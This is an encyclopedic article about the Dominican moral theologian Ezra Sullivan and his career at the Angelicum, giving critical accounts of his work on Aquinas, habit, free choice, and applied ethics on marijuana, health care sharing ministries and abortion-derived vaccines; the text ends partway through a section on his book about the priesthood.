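# Fr. Ezra Sullivan OP: Dominican moral theologian at the Angelicum in Rome

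## Education, ordination and posts in Rome

Ezra Sullivan is an American Catholic priest and Dominican friar who teaches moral theology and psychology at the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas in Rome, known as the Angelicum. Moral theology is the branch of Catholic theology that studies how people should act and what they should become, in the light of faith and reason. Sullivan's main scholarly book, *Habits and Holiness* (2021), is about habit in the thought of Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), the Dominican theologian he draws on in most of his work.

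St. Dominic founded the Order of Preachers, or Dominicans, in the early thirteenth century to preach and teach. Its friars put "O.P." after their names. Sullivan belongs to the order's Province of St. Joseph, which covers the eastern United States and trains its friars at the Dominican House of Studies in Washington, D.C. The order also runs the Angelicum, which has faculties of theology, philosophy, canon law and social sciences. The Angelicum (2022) reported in its autumn newsletter that it had over 1,000 students from more than 100 countries.

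Sullivan comes from California. He told Eric Sammons, the editor-in-chief of *Crisis Magazine*, that he grew up Protestant and entered the Catholic Church in his first year of college. A couple of years later he began to consider the priesthood, because he thought a Catholic man should at least look into it. He joined the Dominicans in Washington in 2004 and became a priest in 2011.

He did not name the college when he told that story. St. John's College, a small American liberal arts college with campuses in Annapolis and Santa Fe, lists *Heroic Habits*, one of his popular books, among books by "Johnnies", its nickname for its students and graduates. So he very likely studied there at some point. But the listing gives no campus, degree or year, and St. John's also has graduate programmes, so he may have been at a different college when he became a Catholic.

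Sullivan's first known post was as associate pastor at St. Gertrude in Cincinnati, where he was serving by January 2012 (Dominican Province of St. Joseph, *Fr. Ezra OP to Speak at Vocation Event in Cincinnati*, 2012). The priory there houses the province's novitiate, where new friars spend their first stage of training. He was due to speak at an evening of music, Mass and a talk for young Catholics.

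After his time in the parish, Sullivan earned a Doctorate in Sacred Theology, the highest theological degree that the Church's own universities award. Candidates normally take a bachelor's degree and then a licence in theology first, and the process can be slow. Another friar of the same province finished his licence in Washington in 2013 and taught for three years before moving to the Angelicum to begin the doctorate, according to a Dominican House of Studies profile. Sullivan may have followed a similar route, but his biographies don't contain enough detail to tell. Catholic Exchange, a Catholic website, and Sammons, in introducing him, both put the parish, the doctorate and the professorship in that order. Neither gives the university, year, dissertation subject or director. The longer speaker biography for Sullivan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lecture that the Thomistic Institute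 in Washington released as a podcast, doesn't give them either.

The byline of Sullivan's *Natural Self-Transcending Love According to Thomas Aquinas* (2014) lists him at the Angelicum without a title, so he could have been a student or a teacher. By 1 December 2018 he was a professor of moral theology there, according to the note on his talk at a conference about the soul and neuroscience. According to the 2026 biography, he taught at the university for eight years, which fits a start in about 2018. His doctorate therefore probably falls between 2012 and 2018.

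The 2026 biography also lists a licence in canon law, the Church's internal legal system, again without a place or date. The two shorter biographies leave the licence out, perhaps because he earned it later or just because they are short. In a 2023 book chapter, he discusses Raymond of Peñafort, a medieval Dominican expert on canon law, in arguing that law and moral theology belong together. He argues against both antinomianism, which rejects law, and legalism, which gives it too much weight.

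The biographies name Sullivan's teaching fields but no individual courses. Theological anthropology, the study of what human beings are in relation to God, is among the keywords of the 2026 lecture, but this does not show that he teaches a course in it.

### The Institute of Spirituality

By 2026 Sullivan was also director of the Angelicum's Institute of Spirituality. The institute dates from 1950 and originally served priests and members of religious orders, but now takes lay people too. It offers a one-year programme in the Dominican spiritual tradition for people who don't plan to take a full course of study in one of the faculties.

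The Angelicum newsletter describes some of the teaching. In the Dominican view, the spiritual life is the Christian life, a life of charity (the love of God and neighbour), so there is no separate path for the specially devout. The body also has a place in prayer, which Michael Sherwin, the American Dominican who became director in 2022, contrasted with a "Cartesian separation" of spirit and body, after the philosopher René Descartes. Sherwin hoped to add classes out in the city, as a kind of Roman pilgrimage, and to see the classics of Dominican spirituality republished with new introductions and more modern language.

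Sherwin still held the post in the summer of 2023, when the Angelicum's *I will give you shepherds after my own heart* listed that summer's missions and talks. Sullivan must have taken over between then and 2026, but the biography has no starting date for him.

### What human beings are finally for

Sullivan published *Seek First the Kingdom* in the English edition of the Catholic journal *Nova et Vetera* in 2010, the year before his ordination and before any of these appointments. The 37-page article answers Germain Grisez (1929–2018), an American moral philosopher who had disagreed with Aquinas about the ultimate purpose of human beings.

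Aquinas held that the ultimate end of human beings is God alone. People reach this end in the beatific vision, the direct sight of God that Catholics believe the blessed have in heaven. In *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings*, Grisez (2008) set out Aquinas's case but rejected its conclusion. He argued that the true end is fulfilment in God's kingdom, a communion that includes the persons of the Trinity and created persons. In his account, human members of the kingdom flourish in every good that belongs to their nature, and their happiness comes in degrees and keeps growing forever.

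Grisez denies that God alone is the ultimate end of human beings, but it would be unfair to read this as putting God second. God is a member of the communion, and CatholicBridge's *On the Ultimate End of Human Beings*, a summary of Grisez's thinking, adds that fallen people can pursue their fulfilment effectively only by seeking the kingdom for God's glory.

Part of the reason for denying it is what Grisez wants from an ultimate end. In another essay, he imagines a man, John, who stays healthy in order to raise his children and practise his profession. Health is then merely useful to John, while the children and the work may be part of his ultimate purpose. An ultimate purpose, on this account, is one that a person intends in every choice, and the kingdom can be such a purpose because John can raise his children for its sake. There is also an argument from Church teaching. Catholic Moral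 Theology's *Fr. Peter Ryan, Moral Theology, and Human Fulfillment* connects Grisez with a passage from the Second Vatican Council in which the good fruits of human effort are found again in the kingdom, cleansed and transfigured. If those goods survive into eternity, it seems odd to leave them out of the ultimate end.

Sullivan starts with the difficulty that makes Grisez's view attractive. People want many things besides God, such as play, bodily health and peace with one another, so it can look as if God could not completely satisfy them. Sullivan replies that Catholic tradition has always taught that God alone is the supreme end. He also argues that a person can seek health or friendship for its own sake, as a real good, and in the same act seek it as an aspect of union with God, so having many desires doesn't require having many ultimate ends.

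Sullivan then distinguishes four meanings of "the kingdom of God". He finds that Grisez's account is compatible with the traditional teaching in two ways and could depart from it in two others. He ends by quoting a different paragraph of the council document that Grisez's sympathisers use, one that describes Christ as the goal of human history.

Aquinas and Grisez disagree less than first appears, at least about what heaven contains. Aquinas thought the blessed would enjoy the company of friends, though he held that perfect happiness does not strictly require it. Grisez would make that company part of the fulfilment itself. They disagree over whether created goods add anything to the happiness of someone who already has God. The appeal to tradition is fair against Grisez, who wrote as a Catholic and accepted the Church's authority, but it can't settle that question by itself, because someone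 still has to explain how a person who possesses God could lack nothing.

### Loving God more than oneself

The 2014 article, which also appeared in *Nova et Vetera*, comes close to supplying the explanation, although its official subject is a different puzzle. Can a person love anything more than himself? Aquinas thought so, and thought that such love of God was natural to human beings. Sullivan examines three passages of the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas's main work, where the argument rests on a comparison between part and whole. The first concerns angels, but Sullivan takes it to teach something about human love as well. In outline:

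1. A part inclines more strongly to the whole it belongs to than to itself.
2. God stands to a created will as a whole stands to a part.
3. So a creature with a rational will inclines to God more than to itself.

Aquinas supports the first premise with cases of sacrifice, such as the hand taking a blow for the body or a citizen dying for the city. The second premise rests on the claim that God is the source of all being, so any good in a creature is a limited share of the goodness God has in full.

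In the second passage, Aquinas distinguishes human nature before sin from human nature now. Intact nature could love God above everything, with God moving it but without the further gift of grace. Damaged nature drifts towards its private good until grace heals it. "Naturally" therefore refers to what human nature is built for, and Aquinas could grant that most people don't live like this. The third passage, on charity, extends the point to all creatures, including stones. Sullivan explains that "love" is an analogy in such cases, because a stone has no feelings or will, only a tendency towards an end.

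Most of the article is about what it means for a good to be common. Food for an army is common in name only, since two soldiers can't eat the same potato. Mozart's *Requiem* is common in a stronger sense, because no singer can perform it alone and each singer's enjoyment takes nothing from the others. Sullivan, following Aquinas, calls the second kind of good common "in causation" because a single thing is the source of good for many, with God as the supreme case.

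Sullivan also uses the choir to explain self-love. One soloist shows off and ruins the piece. Another wants to sing well, but in a way that helps the choir. A third hardly thinks of herself and sings for the sake of the whole. Sullivan thinks the second and third attitudes are compatible, and that neither requires the singer to stop caring about her own good.

Drawing on the Thomist philosopher Charles De Koninck, Sullivan raises the objection that this reasoning sacrifices persons to the collective. If the part exists for the whole, the state would seem free to use up its citizens. He answers, following Aquinas, that the universe contains more kinds of good than any one person does, but a person, unlike any merely material thing, can take in the whole universe by knowing it. The created common good therefore exists most fully in persons, and loving it properly means loving them for their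 own sakes. He concludes that the main common good of creation is friendship, not a perfect political arrangement.

This bears on the dispute with Grisez because, if every created good is a share in God's goodness, someone who has God has not lost whatever was good in the rest. Sullivan quotes Aquinas's claim that only the universal good can satisfy the will and that no created thing is that good. Grisez could still answer that being united to the source of health is different from being healthy. That reply seems reasonable, and the part-whole argument doesn't obviously defeat it.

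The comparison also has weak points. The person, not the hand, chooses to shield the body, so the example may show only that people value their bodies more than their hands. And God has no parts, as Aquinas insisted. Sullivan is aware of the second problem and says that God is a whole only by analogy, in the sense of being complete and containing the goodness of creatures. But then the second premise has to rest on the idea that creatures share in God's goodness, and the bodily and civic examples support it less than they seem to.

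It may also seem selfish to love God because one's own good is safest in him. Sullivan replies that the order of the love matters. A person who reads for the sake of wisdom loves wisdom more than reading, and a person who loves himself for God's sake loves God more than himself. He may know that loving God will perfect him without loving God for that reason. Sullivan doesn't defend the position against John Duns Scotus, the medieval Franciscan who was among its main critics. He calls that a separate task.

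## Habits and Holiness and the work that led to it

Sullivan's articles of 2010 and 2014 dealt with what human beings are for. He then examined how people come to act for that end, given that they bring to every choice a body, an upbringing and a past they mostly didn't choose. He took up this question in two articles of 2019 and then in *Habits and Holiness*, a book of more than 550 pages.

### Free choice and its limits

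In *Objections and Responses to the Existence of Free Choice* (2019), Sullivan weighs three objections to free choice. One comes from neuroscience, and its best-known version starts from Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s, in which brain activity began to build before people reported deciding to move. Another is physicalist determinism, the view that physical laws and the past state of the world settle everything that happens, including what people do. The third is that if habits explain a person's behaviour, it is hard to see what is left for that person to choose.

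Sullivan's answer relies on Aquinas's claim that freedom is rooted in reason. A sheep that sees a wolf can only judge that it should run. A person can compare several courses of action, nearly all of which look good in one respect and bad in another. Working late pays the bills but keeps a father from his children. Aquinas thought that only complete happiness is good in every respect, so nothing less can compel the will.

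Appealing to reason is not enough by itself to defend free will. An old objection is that if the will follows whatever reason finally judges best, and nobody controls that judgement, then reason seems to determine our choices, as physics does for the materialist. *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism* traces the determinist reading of Aquinas from his early reception to the present and argues against it. Aquinas's claim that the will can direct what a person thinks about helps answer the objection.

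Sullivan's *Taking Nature Graciously* (2019) began as a 2016 talk at Blackfriars, the Dominican house in Oxford. In it, he argues that the common sayings "he can't help it, that's the way he is" and "you can be anything you want" are both wrong, and that the idea of habit explains why.

Sullivan's example of the first attitude is Paul Churchland, a Canadian philosopher who expects a finished neuroscience to replace everyday talk of choices and beliefs. Sullivan wants to keep what is true in Churchland's materialism, so he doesn't attack it directly. He retells the case of an accountant whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio treated. After surgeons removed a brain tumour, the man's IQ stayed the same, but he lost his job through carelessness, made a series of foolish financial decisions and lost his marriage. Sullivan grants that bodies and surroundings incline people to virtue or vice, but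 he argues that a person can still take counsel and consent, and in doing so begins to form his own character.

This states Aquinas's position clearly, but Churchland would want a reason to accept it. The accountant is also an awkward case, since the surgery seems to have damaged his ability to take counsel. Aquinas can account for this. He held that reason needs imagination and memory, which work through bodily organs, so an injury can stop someone from using his reason properly. This answer requires admitting that freedom, in practice, depends on a working brain.

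Sullivan illustrates the opposite attitude with the philosopher Michel Foucault, who asked why a life couldn't become a work of art, and the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that humanity could transcend itself. Sullivan agrees that people shape themselves, but he argues that habit, as a "second nature", presupposes a first nature that nobody chose. No amount of training, for example, will let a body live on sulphuric acid. He is less convincing on politics, where he argues that both "you can do anything you want" and excusing victims can lead to tyranny, but gives no cases of either. Anselm Ramelow, in *Delimiting Freedom* (2023), later defended Aquinas against the same two attitudes and pointed out that nobody can consistently hold both.

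Sullivan finds matching theological errors in Martin Luther and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit. In some of his bleaker passages, Luther wrote that sin had left nothing sound in human nature. Sullivan says he cites these to illustrate a tendency, not to sum up Luther's whole career. Teilhard saw evolution as continuing without a break into Christ, which makes grace look like an extension of nature. Aquinas's answer to Luther is that a habit is a quality added to a person, so it can change how he acts without changing what he is. Aquinas counts original sin as a habit of this sort, so sinners remain human and capable of imperfect virtue. His answer to Teilhard is that charity is friendship with God, which requires the person and God to remain distinct.

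### What a habit is for Aquinas

Aquinas gives his general theory of habits in six questions of the *Summa theologiae* (I-II, questions 49–54). A habit (*habitus*) is a quality that disposes its owner well or badly, either in himself or towards some action. It is hard to lose, unlike a passing disposition such as a mood. A habit also requires a power that can act in more than one way, so fire, which can only heat, doesn't need one. The intellect and the will need habits because they can act well or badly in countless ways.

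For Aquinas, a habit is something a person uses when he wants to, whereas in modern English the word usually means a routine done without thinking. Someone who knows grammar has that habit even while asleep. Aquinas allows that trainers can give animals something like a habit, but denies that it is one in the full sense, because the animal cannot choose whether to use it.

William Mattison writes in Catholic Moral Theology's *Custom, Habits, Ongoing Formation* that people with a habit, and not just a disposition, understand what their actions are for and how those aims fit with their other aims. If two men say grace before every meal, one because his family always did and the other to thank God, only the second has the habit on this account.

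### How habits grow and weaken

In the second chapter of *Habits and Holiness*, Sullivan covers Aquinas's theory of the four temperaments. The choleric man, for example, angers quickly because of his bodily make-up. Aquinas thinks this disposition makes courage easier for him and patience harder, but it isn't yet a vice.

Sullivan explains what happens next with the "habit loop" of modern habit science, which consists of a cue, a routine and a reward. *The More than Seven Habits of Highly Holy People*, a review in Thomistica, singles out his use of the loop. Suppose a colleague contradicts the choleric man, he snaps, and the colleague backs down. The man is now more likely to snap next time. Sullivan adds the end for which the person acts, which the loop leaves out. Here it might be keeping other people's respect. If the man notices that people fear him instead, he has a reason to break the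 loop, which would be hard to explain in purely mechanical terms.

A man's first outburst doesn't give him the vice. Aquinas says in question 51 that reason can't master the appetites in one act, so a moral habit needs many. He adds in question 52 that an act strengthens a habit, or prepares for its strengthening, only if it is at least as intense as the habit already is. Simple theories of repetition leave out this condition. Weaker acts prepare for the habit's decline, so a man who practises patience half-heartedly for a year may end up less patient than when he began.

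According to question 53, habits weaken through contrary acts and through disuse, because the passions they once checked start to grow back. This is why resolutions so often fail. David Goodill (2022), a Dominican at Blackfriars who reviewed the book for *New Blackfriars*, quotes Sullivan's view that a single decision can't change a habit. Our feelings follow quick judgements at the level of the senses, and only repeated acts change those judgements. So the choleric man has to teach himself, over many contradictions, to stop seeing them as attacks. If he succeeds, he acquires gentleness, though his temperament may stay much the same.

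Unlike acquired habits, infused habits come directly from God. No number of human acts can produce them, because they are for an end beyond natural human reach. Faith, hope and charity are the main ones, but Aquinas thought there were infused versions of the moral virtues too. Acquired temperance, for example, limits food for the sake of health, while infused temperance may lead someone to fast.

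One bad act doesn't destroy an acquired virtue, but Aquinas held that a single mortal sin, a grave and deliberate one, destroys charity. An infused virtue may also be hard to exercise at first. If a choleric man repents and receives grace, he may still struggle to be gentle, because the dispositions from his old life remain. Sullivan describes infused habits as grafted onto natural ones, which in his view is why the saints keep their personalities.

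### The book

The Catholic University of America Press published *Habits and Holiness* in 2021. The library record gives the same imprint date, and Cokesbury's listing gives 7 May 2021. The online bookseller Christianbook dates it to 2020, probably because the book's Library of Congress number begins with 2020.

The book has ten chapters in three parts: "Subterranean Habits", "Human, Inhuman, and Divine Habits" and "Hacking Your Habits". Sullivan organises it around seven senses of *habitus*:

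1. dispositions from human nature in general, such as instincts
2. dispositions from an individual's own nature, such as temperament
3. dispositions that people acquire without choosing them
4. dispositions that people acquire by choice, including virtues and vices
5. grace, which Aquinas treats as a habit of the soul itself
6. infused virtues, with which people cooperate
7. the Gifts of the Holy Spirit, which make people responsive to God's prompting

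Sullivan's list in *Taking Nature Graciously* also had seven senses of "habit", but it began with clothing, as in a nun's habit, and had no separate entry for grace. The list in *Habits and Holiness* is better, because although clothing is a real sense of the word, readers learn little about human action from it.

Sullivan's central claim is that habit is an analogous concept. The word applies fully to habits people form by choice, and in weaker, related senses to other habits. According to the publisher's description on Cokesbury, most earlier accounts stayed close to the six questions and the virtues, whereas Sullivan also uses Aquinas's commentaries on Aristotle and Scripture. In *The Aims and Arguments of Habits and Holiness*, his 2022 summary of the book, he compares the soul to a reused parchment on which nature, experience and choice have already written.

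Because his concept of habit is so broad, Sullivan sorts acts by how they relate to the will. In Goodill's account, voluntary acts come from the will and involuntary acts go against it. Nonvoluntary acts come from outside a person without opposing what he wants. Imperfectly voluntary acts come from within, but from the senses alone, without deliberation. Sullivan calls habits of the last two kinds "customary" and argues that a good life needs them, because someone who had to deliberate about every impression would never act.

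This helps with several old problems. Children acquire customs before they can choose, so when they begin to choose freely, they start from what other people have given them. Pagans can be virtuous because sin doesn't destroy human nature, but their virtue is imperfect because it can't bring them to eternal happiness.

Akrasia, acting against one's better judgement, is puzzling because the person seems to know better. Aquinas holds that passion keeps the person from applying general knowledge to the particular case. The drinker knows that drunkenness is bad but sees only that this glass would be pleasant. Knowing this doesn't cure him because, as Sullivan argues, sensory judgements change slowly. Aquinas connects heroic virtue with the Gifts of the Holy Spirit. A person prompted by God may act well without the usual deliberation, which could look a lot like instinct from outside.

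The publisher calls the book the first work in English to explore Aquinas's theology of habit "in all of its grandeur and depth". This would be too strong as a claim about habit in general, since the American Jesuit George Klubertanz published *Habits and Virtues*, which drew on the psychology of his day, in 1965. Nicholas Austin's *Aquinas on Virtue* (2017) is also a full-length study in English, though on the narrower subject of virtue. The claim is more plausible if it means that no earlier English book on habit had covered instinct, custom, sin, grace and the Gifts together.

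### The science in the book

Sullivan had already written a review article on David S. Moore's *The Developing Genome* and two books on character by the philosopher Christian B. Miller. He thought Miller explained what motivates behaviour but left out its physical basis, which Moore supplied.

In the book's third chapter, on experience, Sullivan claims that a great many studies confirm Aquinas's points and go beyond them. He describes some of this research in the *New Blackfriars* article. About one in five people who lived closest to the World Trade Center developed post-traumatic stress disorder after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Pregnant women with the disorder had low levels of cortisol, a hormone that helps the body handle stress, and so did their babies. In another study, researchers followed more than a hundred orphans from Romanian institutions, where staff had washed them with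 hoses and rarely held them. Those who spent over six months there did not develop entirely normally, even when families adopted them by the age of two. Researchers in a pilot study also found that the orphans' brains were smaller.

Aquinas wrote that customs from childhood take on the force of nature, and the findings about the orphans support this. The cortisol study is weaker evidence about habits, because a low hormone level isn't a disposition to act in any ordinary sense, and the babies may have inherited it through their mothers' genes rather than acquired it in the womb.

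The research can only illustrate the claims that matter most to the theology. A cortisol test can't show that a disposition inclines the will without forcing it, and nobody has run an experiment on infused charity. Using one concept for so many things creates this problem, because evidence about habits in one sense doesn't automatically apply to habits in another.

The habit loop raises the same problem. Psychologists usually use "habit" to mean a response that a familiar cue triggers after enough repetition, which is closer to Aquinas's custom than to his virtue. In *Virtue and the Psychology of Habit*, Dahm and Breuninger (2022) ask whether virtues are habits in the psychologists' sense. Some months after Sullivan's book came out, they wrote that philosophers had yet to explore this approach fully.

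Jeffrey and Mehari (2022), in *Surprising Empirical Directions for Thomistic Moral Psychology*, respond to a more basic challenge, the situationist claim that situational pressures explain behaviour better than stable traits do. If true, this claim would undermine Aquinas's whole theory and most other theories of virtue.

Rewards are a further difficulty. Timothy Pawl's *The Psychology of Habit Formation and Christian Moral Wisdom on Virtue Formation* (2023) discusses findings that seem at odds with Christian teachers' warnings about motives. For example, someone who gives himself a treat for every kind act may come to do kind acts very reliably without becoming kind. Because Sullivan insists that the end of an action matters, he can say what is missing.

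### Reviews

Sullivan's 2022 summary appeared in an issue of the *American Catholic Philosophical Quarterly* on contemporary Thomistic psychology, which follows the tradition of Aquinas. The two papers on habit and aggression research appeared in the same issue. Such summaries often open a symposium in which critics comment and the author replies. This one may have done so, but no comments or reply have been found.

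Goodill wrote the warmest review, with no real objections. He calls the book groundbreaking and thinks few moral theologians have worked the behavioural sciences so systematically into an account of human action.

Thomistica's reviewer spent a year reading the book with diocesan priests in Wichita, Kansas, who wanted to become better confessors. The reviewer admired it but found its amount of information overwhelming at times. One priest said it had given him confidence in helping people grow in virtue, but he also called it "a bit of a slog through the muck", with too many detours before the practical chapters at the end. Another member of the group read Sullivan's easier *Heroic Habits* alongside it.

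Bridget Jack Jeffries (2023), reviewing the book in *Dignitas*, the journal of the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, was impressed by its range but wanted a more critical reading of Aquinas. Jeffries found only one place where Sullivan admits that Aquinas got his science wrong, and even there Sullivan calls him right in general. The main example of this uncritical reading is Sullivan's treatment of the four temperaments. Jeffries doubts that the existence of modern personality research vindicates them, and this seems correct. Evidence that people differ in stable, partly inborn ways supports Aquinas's general point, but it does not support the choleric and the phlegmatic as types.

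Jeffries also found few practical suggestions for becoming holy, little on prayer, nothing on Bible reading as a habit, and close to thirty typographical or syntactical errors. The complaint about practicality seems to conflict with the priest's praise, but both could be right, because a general account of how people change may help a confessor much more than a reader looking for a daily routine.

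Joseph Bracken, a Jesuit at Xavier University in Cincinnati, admires Sullivan's exposition but doesn't want Catholic moral theology to limit itself to Aquinas. He thinks Aquinas took too much from Aristotle's impersonal and rather deterministic picture of the universe, and that the Franciscans deserve equal attention. He credits John Duns Scotus with seeing that individuals are valuable for their own sake, and he would base the perfection of God and human beings more on free choice than on the mind's attraction to the good.

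That criticism is a little unfair to the book, since Sullivan set out to explain Aquinas. Bracken's charge of determinism also needs more argument, because Aquinas held that God moves the will without taking away its freedom. Still, Sullivan presents Aquinas's theory as true and useful, not just as history, so it is reasonable to ask how it compares with its rivals. Scotus is also the critic Sullivan set aside in 2014.

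## Applied ethics, popular books and media work

Sullivan has applied Aquinas's moral theory to practical questions in three journal articles, on marijuana, health insurance and vaccines. He describes the first two as virtue analyses. This method starts with how a practice affects the people who take part in it, including the dispositions they develop, and uses those effects as the basis for judging the practice.

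### Recreational marijuana

Sullivan wrote *A virtue analysis of recreational marijuana use* (2016) with Nicanor Austriaco, a Dominican and biologist, for the *Linacre Quarterly*, a Catholic medical journal. They begin with studies in which people treat marijuana as a harmless rite of passage that the young give up once they have careers and settled relationships, and they ask whether this view is accurate.

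Sullivan and Austriaco set medicinal use aside, though they grant that the line between medicine and recreation often blurs in practice. They then give three criteria for virtuous recreation, presumably those of Aquinas, who held that amusement shouldn't be indecent or harmful, shouldn't make people lose their balance of mind altogether, and should suit the person, the time and the place. They review the drug's short-term and long-term effects, compare getting high with getting drunk, and examine people's motives for using it. They conclude that recreational use harms the user, belongs to the vice of intoxication and is morally illicit.

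The argument from harm is not enough by itself. Boxing and rich food are bad for people too, but few moralists would condemn every bout or every dessert. The harm also depends on how much someone uses and at what age.

The comparison with drunkenness is stronger. Aquinas thought that drinking wine was fine but that getting drunk on purpose was gravely wrong, because the drinker knowingly gives up the use of reason. This raises the question of why a little marijuana isn't like a glass of wine with dinner. The best reply is probably that the motives differ. People often drink wine for the taste and stop well before they are drunk, whereas most people who smoke marijuana for fun seem to do it to get high. That reply doesn't settle the case of someone who gets only slightly high, whose reason may be no more impaired than after a second glass of wine.

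### Health care sharing

Sullivan's second article in the *Linacre Quarterly* (2021) is about how Americans pay for medical care. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most people to have health insurance or pay a penalty, but exempted members of established health care sharing ministries, religious groups whose members contribute to one another's medical bills. Tennessee's Insurance Division, in *Healthcare Sharing Ministries*, warns consumers that the ministries are not insurance companies, that nobody has to contribute to a member's bills, and that the member remains responsible for them. William C. Duncan of the Sutherland Institute, a think tank in Utah, considers the ministries closer to patients who pay cash than to insurers, since the ministries can run out of money and have no government backing.

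Sullivan asks which arrangement is the more moral way to get care to people, especially the most vulnerable. His charges against government-mandated insurance are:

- injustice
- disrespect for patients' autonomy
- limits on their freedom
- exploitation of patients for profit
- the undermining of conscience rights
- cooperation with evil
- scandal, which in moral theology means leading other people into sin

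"Cooperation with evil" is the technical term for helping someone else do wrong, as when a Catholic's premiums help pay for abortions. After discussing risk, Sullivan lists the possible advantages of sharing ministries. They can respect autonomy and conscience, and let Catholics bear witness to their faith by carrying one another's burdens in charity and solidarity.

His case is strongest on conscience, because members can join a group that won't pay for things they think wrong. It is harder to make on solidarity. *The Health-Sharing Duck* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) argues that sharing ministries attract mainly healthy people because they don't cover pre-existing conditions, mental health care or routine care. When the healthy leave the insurance market, those who remain pay more. Some members also move to regulated insurance once they fall ill, which makes the problem worse.

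This is a serious objection by Sullivan's own standard, because people with diabetes need others to share the burden, yet a ministry may leave them out. A ministry could cover everyone on equal terms, but then its costs would rise and its healthier members would have a reason to leave. Governments require people to buy insurance largely to prevent this.

His complaint about compulsion was also somewhat weaker by the time he published, because Congress had reduced the federal penalty to zero from 2019. But his complaints about profit and conscience don't depend on the penalty. He is wise to call the advantages of the ministries "potential", because The Regulatory Review also reported that insurance regulators in Washington, Texas and Colorado had acted against one ministry and its affiliated company.

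### Vaccines and abortion

The third article, *Using Abortion-Derived Vaccines: A Moral Analysis*, is much longer, at 99 pages in *Nova et Vetera*, Vol. 19, No. 4 (2021). Sullivan wrote it with Leon Kuriakos Pereira, another Dominican, and added notes to it in October 2022. In *Abortion-derived vaccines, the forgotten truths*, a shorter piece for the general public, Pereira (2021) introduces himself as a medical doctor, a moral theologian and a priest.

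They ask whether people may receive vaccines developed with cells descended from an aborted child. The cells come from abortions decades ago, and laboratories have grown them ever since. Some companies grew their COVID-19 vaccines in such cells. According to Church Life Journal's *You Can Have Your Tylenol Too*, the makers of the first two vaccines available in the United States used HEK 293, a cell line that very probably came from an aborted fetus, in confirmatory tests.

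Catholic moralists usually approach such cases through the theory of cooperation with evil. Formal cooperation, which means contributing to a wrong while sharing the wrongdoer's intention, is always wrong. Contributing without sharing that intention is material cooperation and may be acceptable, depending on how close the contribution is to the wrong and how good the reason for it is.

The Vatican's doctrinal office, then called the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, applied this theory in a note of 21 December 2020. In a passage that Human Life International's *May Catholics Get the COVID Vaccine?* reproduces, the Congregation wrote that people who receive the vaccines cooperate only materially, passively and remotely in the original abortion, and that the duty to avoid such cooperation doesn't bind them in grave danger, such as the pandemic. It therefore judged the vaccines morally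 licit where no irreproachable alternative was available. It added that vaccination should as a rule be voluntary, and that using the vaccines doesn't imply approval of the cell lines. The American bishops issued a statement the same month, and The Pillar's *The ultimate Catholic coronavirus vaccine morality explainer* treats the two as giving the same guidance.

Sullivan and Pereira conclude that receiving such a vaccine may be acceptable under certain conditions, but that nobody should recommend one without qualification. Whether someone may accept a vaccine is a separate question from whether others should recommend it. An elderly man with bad lungs and no alternative has a grave reason to accept it. A blanket recommendation would also cover people with much weaker reasons, and if it came from Catholics, it could suggest that they don't mind how the makers developed the vaccine. That matters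 to Sullivan and Pereira, who call abortion one of the gravest evils of the age and see the pandemic as a chance for the Church to recommit itself to defending human life.

These reservations are consistent with the Vatican's position and differ from it mostly in emphasis, since the Congregation was answering people who wanted to know whether they could take the vaccine. The reservations are also older than the pandemic. The American bishops' conference (USCCB) quoted earlier Vatican teaching that a serious danger to health can justify using such a vaccine, but that everyone has a duty to make their disagreement known and to ask for other types.

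Other Catholics who oppose abortion took positions on either side of this one. In March 2021, a group of scholars declared that people could use the vaccines "without fear of moral culpability", as quoted in the de Nicola Center for Ethics and Culture's *Center Director Coauthors Statement on Moral Acceptability of COVID-19 Vaccines*. In *Points to Consider on COVID-19 Vaccines and Abortion-Derived Cell Lines*, the National Catholic Bioethics Center said people should accept such a vaccine only "under protest" and could legitimately decline it, though it allowed that vaccination can be an act of charity. Sullivan and Pereira seem closer to the Bioethics Center than to the scholars.

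No published reply to their article has turned up. Some opponents of abortion criticized the scholars' statement, and the philosopher Christopher Tollefsen defended its main claims in *Cell Lines of Illicit Origins and Vaccines* (2023).

That dispute is about whether taking the vaccine helps sustain the wrong. The scholars accept that the vaccine has a causal link to a past abortion, but deny that using it contributes to abortion. This seems right about the past, since nobody can contribute to something already over. The future is less clear, because steady demand may encourage companies to keep using these cell lines or to make new ones. But that is a better reason to protest and press the companies for alternatives than to refuse a vaccine in an emergency.

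Sullivan and Pereira's conclusion is rather weak, because doctors recommend hardly any medicine without qualification. Its demands depend on how strict its conditions are. If a serious risk to health is enough, a great many people met the condition in 2021, and the practical advice is close to the Vatican's.

### Heroic Habits

TAN Books, a Catholic publisher, released *Heroic Habits* on 7 September 2021, a few months after Sullivan's academic book *Habits and Holiness*. *Heroic Habits* has 264 pages, less than half as many as the earlier book. The publisher recommends it to Catholics who want practical help with the spiritual life, and to students and spiritual directors.

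Sullivan again combines Aquinas with habit science, as he did in the longer, academic *Habits and Holiness*. He adds the lives of the saints as models and makes practical advice on forming virtues and breaking vices one of the main elements, whereas in *Habits and Holiness* it came only in the final chapters. This partly answers the complaint that the academic book had too little practical advice.

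The publisher quotes this line from the book: "A habit is what makes us saints or sinners." This is fair to Aquinas if "habit" includes infused habits such as charity. But the rest of the quotation is about repeated choices, and a reader could easily conclude that enough practice makes a person holy, which Aquinas would have rejected. The publisher lists cooperation with grace among the book's themes, so Sullivan presumably addresses this.

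### The priesthood and public speaking

*Alter Christus: Priestly Holiness on Earth and in Eternity* (Sophia Institute Press, 2022) began as a retreat that Sullivan preached in Italian to diocesan priests in Verona, at the invitation of a monsignor at the Vatican. He then revised the talks into an English book. The title means "another Christ", a traditional phrase for a priest. He wrote the book mainly for diocesan priests, but told Sammons that far more lay people than priests had given him feedback on it.

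That interview, for *Crisis Magazine*, is probably from 2023, since Sammons says the book came out the year before. Sullivan describes the priesthood as the extension of Christ through time and space. He says all baptised people can offer themselves to God, but only a priest can offer Christ's own sacrifice at Mass, and he does so as an instrument. Sullivan borrows an image from the Spanish saint Josemaría Escrivá, in which the donkey that carried Christ into Jerusalem thinks the crowd is throwing the flowers for it.

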